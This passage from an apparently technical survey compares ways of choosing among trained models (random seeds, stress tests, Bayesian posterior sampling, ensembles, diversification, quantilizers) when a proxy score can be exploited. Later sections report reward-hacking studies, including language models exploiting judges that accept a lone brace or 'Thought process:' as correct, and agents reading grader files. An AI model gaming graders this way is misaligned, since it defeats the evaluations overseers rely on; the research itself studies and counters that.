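Across the 12 stress tests of language inference, ten correlations were positive and two were slightly negative. Only three had intervals that excluded zero, and all three were positive. These intervals may be too narrow, because each group of 20 models shares a pretraining run. Even so, these results give no evidence that the highest scorer relies more on shortcuts than the others do. For BiT on ObjectNet, picking one of the 30 models at random instead of the top scorer would lose about half a percentage point.

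The one hint in the other direction comes from gender stereotypes. In a task that scores how similar two sentences are, D'Amour and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models that did the task almost equally well. More accurate models relied on gender slightly more, with a rank correlation of 0.21. At that strength, the top scorer of 100 models would rely on gender about half a standard deviation more than a random pick. But the confidence interval for the rank correlation extends down to zero, and in the pronoun task the correlation was only 0.08.

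Their study of genetic risk scores comes closest to a direct comparison of the two rules. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can replace another in a prediction with little loss of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure by choosing variants at random from each group of near-duplicates, and included the predictor a popular software tool would choose. The tool's choice did slightly better than the random ones on British test data but no better on people from other backgrounds, so random choice showed no advantage in either case.

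The case for random choice is stronger when somebody is trying to make a particular model fail. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simple network with a random first layer that training leaves unchanged. In the limit of large networks and datasets, any two networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary inputs. But for each one, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error while hardly affecting the other. An attacker who prepares such a shift for a known model would therefore gain little against a newly drawn one, but random choice would not hinder an attacker who can examine the model after it is drawn.

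### Choosing by stress test

When runs differ in how much they use a shortcut, a random pick gives the average result, and choosing with a stress test can do better. The table compares these selection rules on the HANS pairs where word overlap fails. The average and standard deviation (12 points) come from McCoy and colleagues, and the correlation of 0.07 comes from the larger BERT models. Estimates of a maximum assume normally distributed results.

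| Way of choosing a run | Expected accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|
| At random | 28% |
| Highest ordinary score of 100 | about 30% |
| Best of 10 on the stress test | about 46% |
| Best of 100 on the stress test | 55% (observed) |

Given the interval for the correlation, the second row could be anywhere from about 24% to 36%, but its difference from the first row is small across that range. Testing just ten runs for the shortcut improves the result far more, although even the best of 100 runs is barely better than guessing.

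A stress test has sampling noise too, so a run can get the best score by luck. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, applied Jordan's split-test check to *certified robustness*. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no pixel change smaller than a given size will alter the network's answer. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits and ten on photographs of Mars that may show frost, and tried to certify each network on 100 images.

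The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified robustness at one size of change averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Their rankings on the first 50 images nearly matched their rankings on the other 50, with correlations from 0.97 to 0.99. For the Mars networks, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of the change.

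Le and Cao conclude that lucky seeds can't be relied on to stay lucky, but the weak correlations may partly reflect the size of the test. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79. Results on 50 images are also noisier than results on 100. If $r$ is the correlation between two halves, a standard formula gives the share of variance in the full test that is real as

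$$\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

For $r = 0.31$ this is 0.47. The best of the ten Mars networks would then keep about half of its apparent lead on new images, whereas Jordan's lucky seeds would keep about a twentieth. Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy, so the networks may differ in training time as well as seed.

One objection to picking the most robust seed is that it amounts to tuning on the test data. Another is that a large gain from the seed alone gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. The first is easy to address by choosing the seed on one set of images and reporting the result on another. The second is harder to answer, because a run can pass the stress test for reasons that don't carry over to deployment.

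The results of D'Amour and colleagues give some support to this worry. Scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, except for pairs that tested nearly the same thing. HANS scores had correlations between about −0.1 and 0.2 with scores on the other language tests. Jordan found the same pattern with images. Accuracy on sketches was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on ObjectNet, and was moderately correlated only with accuracy on another collection that contains many sketch-like pictures. Choosing a run because it resists one shortcut is therefore close to choosing at random with respect to the others, and people can only test for shortcuts they have thought of.

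When a shortcut has been anticipated, choosing a single model can also work better than averaging the predictions of many. D'Amour and colleagues averaged the predictions of all 50 ResNet-50 models, and the average did worse on pixelated images than the best single model.

### Shortcuts that every run learns

Choosing a run at random or by stress test can help only if some runs are better than others. On HANS pairs with a passive sentence, such as "the clerk was thanked by the judge" followed by "the clerk thanked the judge", none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs got more than 4% right. On pairs where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, accuracy ranged from 1% to 14%. The exploit share for these shortcuts is practically 100%, so a stress test can only reveal the problem.

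Other experiments also found defects that don't depend on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 20 sets of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) on the same text. All 20 sets contained strong gender stereotypes, but the statistical significance of some racial associations depended on the seed. In the chest X-ray data of Lockfisch and colleagues, every run misdiagnosed some of the same images. They also tested a rule that gives a diagnosis only when several networks agree and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. This rule caught many of the errors that varied with the seed, but not the ones that every run shared.

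Such defects aren't necessarily structural in the earlier sense, because training may find the shortcut every time even when an honest solution would score just as well. D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time of day, and its ordinary score was as high as before, so the model did not need that feature. But the new model could still recover the time of day from the rest of the records with 85% accuracy, so removing the feature may not have removed the shortcut.

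McCoy and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of sentence types, or using models with stronger built-in preferences for the right kind of rule. Either would change the distribution that retraining samples from. Changing the network's size can also change this distribution. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger version of the same network, the runs disagreed on some images that every run of the smaller version had misdiagnosed. A defect that appears in every run of one set-up may therefore vary between runs of another. McCoy and colleagues started all 100 runs from the same pretrained BERT, and expect that repeating the pretraining would have produced more variation.

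## Posterior sampling and ensembles under changed conditions

Retraining with new seeds samples models in whatever proportions the training method happens to produce. A Bayesian posterior sets those proportions by a rule. It multiplies the *prior* probability $p(w)$ of each setting of a network's weights $w$ by the *likelihood* $p(D \mid w)$, the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the labels in the training data $D$, and rescales:

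$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The likelihood acts as the proxy score. A *Bayesian model average* draws many networks from the posterior and averages the probabilities they predict.

The *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) solution is the setting of the weights where the posterior is highest, so it maximizes $\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)$. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, the second term is a penalty on the squared weights. MAP is then argmax selection with a preference for small weights, which is close to how people ordinarily train networks.

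A random draw almost never lands near that highest point. Suppose 10,000 of the weights have no effect on the fit, and the prior gives each a standard deviation of 0.1. MAP sets them all to zero, while a typical draw lies at a distance of about 10 from the MAP solution.

### Accuracy on distorted images

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared posterior averaging with MAP on images that differ from the training images. They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that approximates the posterior closely. For a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the posterior average beat MAP by more than five percentage points on ordinary test images. On the most heavily pixelated images, which people could still recognize easily, the posterior average reached 44% accuracy and MAP reached 69%.

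HMC takes so much computation that their other experiments used small networks, with 90 samples in each average. The table gives percent accuracy for a fully connected network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The middle column is for a rougher approximation that treats all the weights as independent.

| Test images | MAP | Rough posterior average | HMC posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
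| Random noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |

HMC did worse than the rough approximation on every kind of distorted image, so the bad predictions come from the posterior itself, not from inaccurate sampling.

Posterior averaging had similar problems with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. With one common prior, the posterior average did no better than guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten separately trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the posterior averages scored nearly 20 points lower than MAP. But when networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs from another collection, the posterior average beat MAP but not the ensemble.

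### Weights that the data leave undetermined

Izmailov and colleagues trace much of the damage to inputs that never vary. In MNIST, many pixels near the edge are black in every training image, which means their value is zero. Let $w_i$ be a weight on such a pixel and $w_{-i}$ all the other weights. The network multiplies $w_i$ by zero on every training image, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats $w_i$ as independent of the rest, the posterior splits into two factors:

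$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w_{-i})\, p(w_{-i})}{p(D)} \cdot p(w_i).$$

Training leaves the distribution of $w_i$ at the prior, so each posterior draw gives this weight a random value, while MAP sets it to zero, where the prior is highest.

The difference has an effect only when a test image has non-black pixels at the edge. Suppose noise gives 100 of these pixels a value of 1, and their sampled weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each first-layer unit in a sampled network then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 1, while units in the MAP network receive no extra input.

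Averaging over posterior draws cancels these errors in linear regression, where Izmailov and colleagues show that the posterior average and MAP make the same predictions. Any single draw still has the full random error. Most neural networks are not linear, so the errors need not cancel. For example, a common type of unit replaces negative values with zero. If its input is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output averages 0.4, and averaging over draws does not remove this offset.

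The argument extends to any weighted sum of inputs that is constant across the training data. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise badly hurt the posterior average but not MAP. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation instead, the two were about equally robust. A nearly constant input causes almost the same problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains that the effect of such an input is hard to distinguish from that of the model's constant term using the data, so the posterior allows both low and high weights for it.

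Very small training sets leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, MAP reached 66% accuracy and the posterior average 53%. With 1,000, both reached 90%.

A random draw therefore also randomizes whatever the proxy does not measure. MAP avoids this because its prior favors small weights, which determines what the training score does not. Maximizing the score alone would not avoid it. Zero is a good default weight for a pixel that has never carried information, but it would not be a good default for every property the proxy does not measure.

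Retraining with new seeds also randomizes the weights on black pixels, but usually by much less than drawing from the posterior. Without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent leaves these weights at their random starting values, which are usually small. Izmailov and colleagues found that smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most kinds of distorted digits.

### Altered priors and a planted shortcut

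If the random values come from the prior, a different prior can limit them. The first prior that Izmailov and colleagues propose gives the first-layer weights the covariance matrix $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In directions where the training inputs never vary, the weights have variance $\epsilon$ and so stay close to zero. This prior made the posterior average competitive with ensembles for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

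For the convolutional network on MNIST, the first prior raised accuracy under random noise from 33% to 58%, but hardly helped with brightness or fog. Brightening adds a constant $c$ to every pixel, which shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. With a second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, the model average matched or beat MAP on all but two kinds of distorted digits. The researchers designed this prior after diagnosing the failure, so its success doesn't show that sampling would withstand a change nobody had anticipated.

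They also tested a shortcut, using a version of MNIST in which ten added pixels reveal the label in every training image but not in the test images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7 | 48.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 88.7 | 73.0 |
| Posterior average, normal prior | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Posterior average, first altered prior | 87.0 | 64.4 |

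Here sampling beat MAP by 2 points for one network and 16 for the other. MAP's default does not help because it drives a weight to zero only if the weight does not improve the fit, and weights on the added pixels improve the fit a great deal. The altered prior does not help either. It gives the weights on the added pixels more freedom because those pixels vary a lot across the training images.

Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to proxy exploitation, and its result favours sampling. But the ensemble of ordinary MAP networks scored 24 points above a single MAP network in the convolutional case, which suggests that much of the gain comes from averaging. So a single posterior draw might not have beaten MAP.

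### One draw, an average or a vote

For many measures of loss, an average is never worse than a single random draw is on average. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles to forecast El Niño, gives the reason. Such losses are *convex*, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\ell\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(f_k),$$

where $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\ell$ the loss. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Their losses, measured by the negative logarithm, are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. The averaged prediction gives it 50%, for a loss of 0.69.

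Averaging more posterior samples can also improve accuracy, which the inequality does not cover. On digits with scattered black and white pixels, Izmailov and colleagues got 85% accuracy by averaging 10 samples and 91% by averaging 100. On brightened digits, more samples made no clear difference, and accuracy stayed below 25% even with 1,200.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found a similar limit in networks pretrained to make predictions for new tables of data. Within the range covered in pretraining, sampling weights with one method worked 0.2–2.5% better than using that method's average weights, and about eight samples were enough to get the benefit. Outside that range, no number of samples helped. Ensembles of separately trained networks beat their average member at every model size.

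Ensembles tend to outperform Bayesian networks more generally. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem (2025) argues that an ensemble is an exact Bayesian average under a prior that the training data determine and that allows only a few specific settings of the weights. This is consistent with the black-pixel explanation, since such a prior allows little randomness in the weights.

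When the outcome is either success or failure, the guarantee from convexity does not apply. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found a case in which a vote did worse than a random draw. A simulated taxi had to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs and trained 100 networks to imitate it, varying only the random seed. Using *model checking*, which calculates the exact probability of each outcome, they found that 82 networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Many of these still differed in which inputs affected their outputs most.

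They took five of these policies and asked for more jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all of them.

| Choice | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy at random | 100% | 88% | 42% | 5% | 0% |
| Majority vote on each action | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of the five, in hindsight | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |

The five policies tie exactly on the original task, so the first row describes argmax selection too. At seven jobs, the vote always succeeds, although only one of the five policies does so alone. The vote probably works because the policies go wrong in different situations and can correct each other's actions. At eight jobs, only one policy ever succeeds, and the others outvote it. Five policies and one simulated task are too few to show reliably how often each pattern occurs.

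Gross and colleagues also considered a *permissive* policy, which in each situation allows any action that at least one of the five policies would take. The best policy within those limits has a success rate of 100% even for ten jobs, but finding it requires a search with an accurate model of the new task. Choosing randomly among the allowed actions might not do as well.

### When every member makes the same error

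Jensen's inequality compares an ensemble with its average member, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement if all the members are wrong in the same way. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example, using images that each combine four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. In training, any one of the four is enough to predict the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one picture informative and randomizes the others.

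They trained 32 networks with different seeds and repeated the experiment five times. Every network relied on the digit alone, and none did better than chance when another picture carried the information. If the digit is the shortcut, the exploit share under retraining is 100%, as it nearly was for some HANS shortcuts. Averaging does not help either.

To fix this, they train the networks together and penalize them for being alike. For each training example, they compute each network's *input gradient*, which describes how its output would change if the input changed slightly. The penalty grows as the gradients of two networks point in more similar directions. The networks agree on the training data because they all have to fit the same labels, but their predictions diverge on inputs further from that data.

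With this penalty, every collection of 32 networks included some that used each of the four pictures. The best network for house numbers reached 82% accuracy, compared with 90% for a network trained when only the house number was informative. For the small photographs, the figures were 61% and 69%. More networks still used the digit or the clothing than the harder pictures, so a network picked at random would be more likely to use an easy feature.

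Teney and colleagues also compared a random pick, an average and the best member on two more realistic tasks. One is recognizing activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice when the training pictures showed people climbing rocks. The other is recognizing objects in a style of picture absent from training, such as sketches. Each collection has 64 networks, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

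| Task and collection | Random member | Average of all | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, different seeds | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Activities, trained to differ | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Picture styles, different seeds | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| Picture styles, trained to differ | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |

Even a network picked at random did better when the networks were trained to differ from one another. Their explanation is that ordinary training already finds the simplest solutions, so networks that differ from these can only be more complex, and more complex solutions happen to be better on these tasks. They do not expect this to hold for every task.

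The scores in the last column are biased upward because they come from networks chosen using the test results. But some of the advantage carries over to other images. On a separate collection of photographs, the network that did best on one of the picture styles scored 80, compared with 75 for the best ordinary network and 50 for chance.

### Disagreement followed by a choice

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that trains one network with several *heads*, each of which makes its own prediction. All heads learn to predict the training labels. On unlabelled examples from the new conditions, training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because two heads could give opposite answers while using the same feature.

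Someone then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. For example, suppose all training pictures of cows have grass in the background and all pictures of camels have sand. One head may learn to recognize the animal and another the background. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to show which head learned the animal.

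They tested this on photographs of water birds and land birds, where every water bird in the training set appeared against water and every land bird against land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that scored worst. An ordinary ensemble with two members reached 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better member raised this only to 36.0%, because both members had learned much the same thing. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels, reached 82.4%.

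If one head follows the bird and the other the background, picking a head at random gives an exploit share of one half. Even without labels, disagreement training is therefore a big improvement on retraining, and a little information removes most of the remaining risk. In a similar task with pictures that pair a digit with a vehicle, one label was enough to find the better head.

Averaging the heads loses some of this advantage. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) trained four DivDis heads on the original bird photographs, which do include some birds against the wrong background. The best head reached 87.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 78.3% for the ensemble. The gap was smaller with the paper's own method, where the best head reached 83.2% and the ensemble 80.6%.

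A compromise between averaging and choosing is to give better heads more weight. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) multiply a head's weight by $e^{-1}$ for each error it makes on a few labelled examples, so a head with three fewer errors than another gets about 20 times the weight. This worked well for reward models that had to fit particular users' preferences, but in four other tests under changed conditions it did no better than an equal average. The researchers suspect that no combination of the heads produced the right behaviour in those tests.

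### The limits of training for disagreement

Disagreement helps only if it separates the shortcut from the intended rule. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this depends heavily on the unlabelled examples. It compares DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled example. If the first model has learned a shortcut that is wrong on all of these examples, the intended rule disagrees with it on all of them, so D-BAT can find the intended rule. If the shortcut is right on half of them, the intended rule agrees with it on that half, which is the pattern DivDis trains for and D-BAT rules out.

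Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy outside its best conditions. If the shortcut works on all the unlabelled examples, neither method can detect it.

The network's design and pretraining mattered almost as much. Switching from the best pretrained network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, even though Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always pick the best model in the ensemble. On the bird photographs with matching backgrounds, D-BAT reached 57% and DivDis 49% with the second-best network. Using five models instead of two didn't close the gap, and DivDis got worse with 64.

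They also prove that a large and varied collection can consist entirely of bad models. For example, if the right answer to both of two test cases is yes, one model could answer no to both, another no and yes, and a third yes and no. Any two agree on at most one case, and none gets more than one right. For $n$ test cases, there can be $2n - 1$ models that pairwise agree on at most half of the cases without any beating chance. A varied collection is therefore useful only if training already tends towards rules that make sense for the task.

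More recent methods encourage disagreement in other ways. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) trains an ensemble whose members compare each image with different learned examples. On the bird photographs, some of these examples matched recognizable but unlabelled groups, such as diving birds on open water or large birds in flight. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to classify clean satellite images correctly but to disagree on blurred ones. This needs no examples from the new conditions, but heads that disagree on blurred images may still share a shortcut unrelated to blur.

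*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ensembles of small language models did better than larger single models on data unlike their training data. Methods designed to find different solutions were less successful. One overcame the preference for simple features on pictures that pair a digit with a photograph, but failed on harder tasks. When trained on only the difficult examples, models either reached the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or learned new shortcuts.

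## Experiments with agents trained on flawed rewards

An agent trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data by acting, so it can discover exploits that nobody put there, whereas a classifier can learn only the shortcuts in its training data. Carey tested quantilizing agents in this setting on small tasks, as did Everitt and colleagues.

### Copying the highest-scoring players

Carey changed three standard simulated tasks so that the reward shown to the agent differed from the true one, and collected recordings of people attempting each task.

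| Task | Human attempts | Proxy reward | True objective | What a proxy-maximizing agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean of a one-legged robot | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

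To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human attempts by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a network to copy the players' actions in those attempts. Carey reports results for $q$ values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five seeds. For comparison, an imitator copied all the attempts, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy.

The quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on true reward in all three tasks. They clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, and only at $q = 0.01$. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than the imitator.

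In theory, the quantilizer should have done best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the proxy never underrates an attempt and the quantilizer's guarantee therefore holds. But a limited sample of human behaviour weakens that guarantee in practice. At $q = 0.01$, the network had about 38 attempts to copy in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

The method succeeded in Hopper because human attempts with more forward lean tended to perform better, so the attempts with the most lean were also better than average. Lean became a bad proxy for performance only when an agent maximized it.

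Most of the advantage over the maximizing agent seems to come from copying people. The imitator ignored the proxy, yet it did better than the quantilizers in two tasks and about as well as most of them in the third. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of choosing randomly. One way to do that might be to compare a quantilizer with an agent that copies only the single highest-scoring attempt. In Hopper, the agents used the average of the movements that the network predicted for each joint instead of drawing actions at random, so if half the players would push a joint forward and half would push it back, the agent left it still. The one clear win over imitation therefore came from selecting good demonstrations.

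### A gridworld with a corrupt tile

The experiment by Everitt and colleagues uses no human data, so it tests the random choice more directly. An agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles have 0.1.

The quantilizing agent from the theorem picks a random tile with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. *Q-learning*, a standard method, estimates the value of each action and here takes the one with the highest estimate about 90% of the time. A second version of Q-learning chooses actions with the softmax rule instead. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last column gives the average true reward from choosing among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile with equal probability.

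| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.2$ | Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.5$ | Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.8$ | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent earned far more true reward than the other agents, and about as much as it would by choosing with equal probability among the tiles that meet its threshold. All three thresholds admit the same tiles because no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so the differences between their results could be due to chance.

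With one goal tile, runs settled on the goal much less often than they would in a fair draw. At $\delta = 0.8$, the average of 0.05 means that only about one run in 20 did so, instead of one in two. The paper does not explain this. The theorem described earlier would guarantee an average of 0.64 at this threshold if most states had high true rewards, but most tiles in this grid are nearly worthless.

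Everitt and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Circling scored about 20% more than winning, so a random draw would need a tolerance of about that size to include any winning policies. A conventional tolerance of 1–3% would include only variations on circling.

### When every training run exploits

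In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, students change the reward for falling into a pit. If that reward exceeds 7.774, the best policy under the written reward is to head for the nearest pit. At a reward of 20, the Q-learning agents from all ten seeds learned to do this, so choosing randomly among them would always select an agent that exploits the reward.

At a reward of 5, avoiding the pit is still optimal, but the agent headed for it because it had not been trained enough. Randomizing also weakens optimization, so it can lead an agent to an exploit whenever the exploit is easy to find and a policy that avoids it scores higher.

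Larger simulations show equally little variation between seeds. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare agents trained on a proxy with a *base policy* of ordinary behaviour, in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is short commutes. The agent learned to block on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast but leaves other cars waiting indefinitely.
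- In pandemic control, the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, the proxy is the cost of insulin and the true objective is the patient's health.
- In language model training, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true objective.
- In a gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes but gets extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

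When the agents maximized the proxy without restraint, their median true reward over five seeds fell below the base policy's in every environment. The shortfall was at least 2.5 times the standard deviation between seeds, and in glucose control it was more than 300 times. These figures imply that at most one run in pandemic control matched the base policy, and no run in the other environments did. The exploit share under retraining was therefore close to 100%.

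### Which exploit training finds first

An agent can learn an exploit only after trying it and getting a reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict exploits before training. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, and a second language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. The study covers 14 such patterns.

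The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each problem and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. For each pattern, let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that consist of it, and $a$ the share of cases in which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, the pattern's *exposure* is

$$256 \cdot p \cdot a,$$

the number of rewarded examples that it supplies per step at the start.

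The unmodified model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with examples of each pattern. They varied these amounts independently of how often the judges accepted each pattern. Of the 36 main training runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, easy or hard problems, and three seeds. Nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no added patterns.

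In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the model produced most often in only two. Exposure also predicted the first exploit in all six later runs with just two added patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and in three of four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern. When the rule blocked the pattern that the model had previously exploited first, the model exploited a different one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

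A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of the model's answers correctly and another graded 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, however, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept a lone brace as a correct answer.

All 12 cases were on hard problems. An exploit gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other answers, and on hard problems most of those are wrong. GRPO also gives more weight to rare successes. If the judge accepts a share $u$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of

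$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-u)}{8u}}.$$

This is 1.9 when $u$ is 20%, roughly the early rate on hard problems, and 0.7 when $u$ is 65%, roughly the rate on easy ones.

Exposure did not predict which exploit would ultimately prevail. In several runs, the judge accepted another pattern more often than the first one, and that pattern later overtook it. The earlier formula for KL-penalized training gives a simple model of both stages. It weights each kind of answer by $e^{\eta a}$, where $a$ is the judge's acceptance rate and a larger $\eta$ means stronger optimization. Suppose exploit A makes up 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, exploit B makes up 1% and is accepted 90% of the time, and ordinary answers are accepted 20% of the time.

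| Strength of optimization $\eta$ | Exploit A | Exploit B | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 88% |
| 4 | 15% | 13% | 72% |
| 8 | 21% | 58% | 20% |
| 16 | 3% | 97% | 0.1% |

A has the higher exposure and is more common at first, but B becomes more common once optimization is strong. An exploit that starts at one answer in 10,000, with the same acceptance as B and no competition from other exploits, would reach half of all answers only at an $\eta$ of about 13. Rare exploits therefore stay rare under light optimization, but common ones can spread quickly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that training policies of this form, which choose their outputs at random, can lower the share of acceptable outputs even when the reward looked predictive in the training data.

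Rare exploits are even harder to learn than the formula suggests, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never samples. None of the three control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* similarly reports that seven intended exploiting policies failed to emerge in a small model that plays a word game. Both cases involve small models and short training. A larger model, or one trained for longer, will sample more unusual answers.

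These results suggest that repeated runs from the same starting model, against the same judge, tend to find the same exploit, so choosing randomly among them offers little variety. Sampling from the starting model, or from a lightly optimized one, is safer as long as that model rarely produces exploits.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives language model agents realistic tasks that they can complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as reading the grader's files. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same pretraining, but V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of episodes and R1-Zero in 13.9%. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning. Because the two differ in all of their later training, reinforcement learning may not be the whole cause of the gap.

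A 0.1-quantilizer that used the first model as its reference policy would exploit the proxy at most 6% of the time, while one that used the second could exploit it every time. Closing the loopholes worked better than either quantilizer would. Restricting what the agents could read and change, along with other measures, cut exploit rates by 88% without reducing task success.

### Policies that act at random

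A single policy can also be random in itself, by choosing its actions by chance. *Maximum-entropy* training encourages this by adding a bonus for unpredictability to the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the entropy of the policy in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. For a single decision, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. A KL penalty leads to the same policy if its reference policy gives every action the same probability. The entropy bonus therefore keeps the agent close to random behaviour, which there is no reason to trust.

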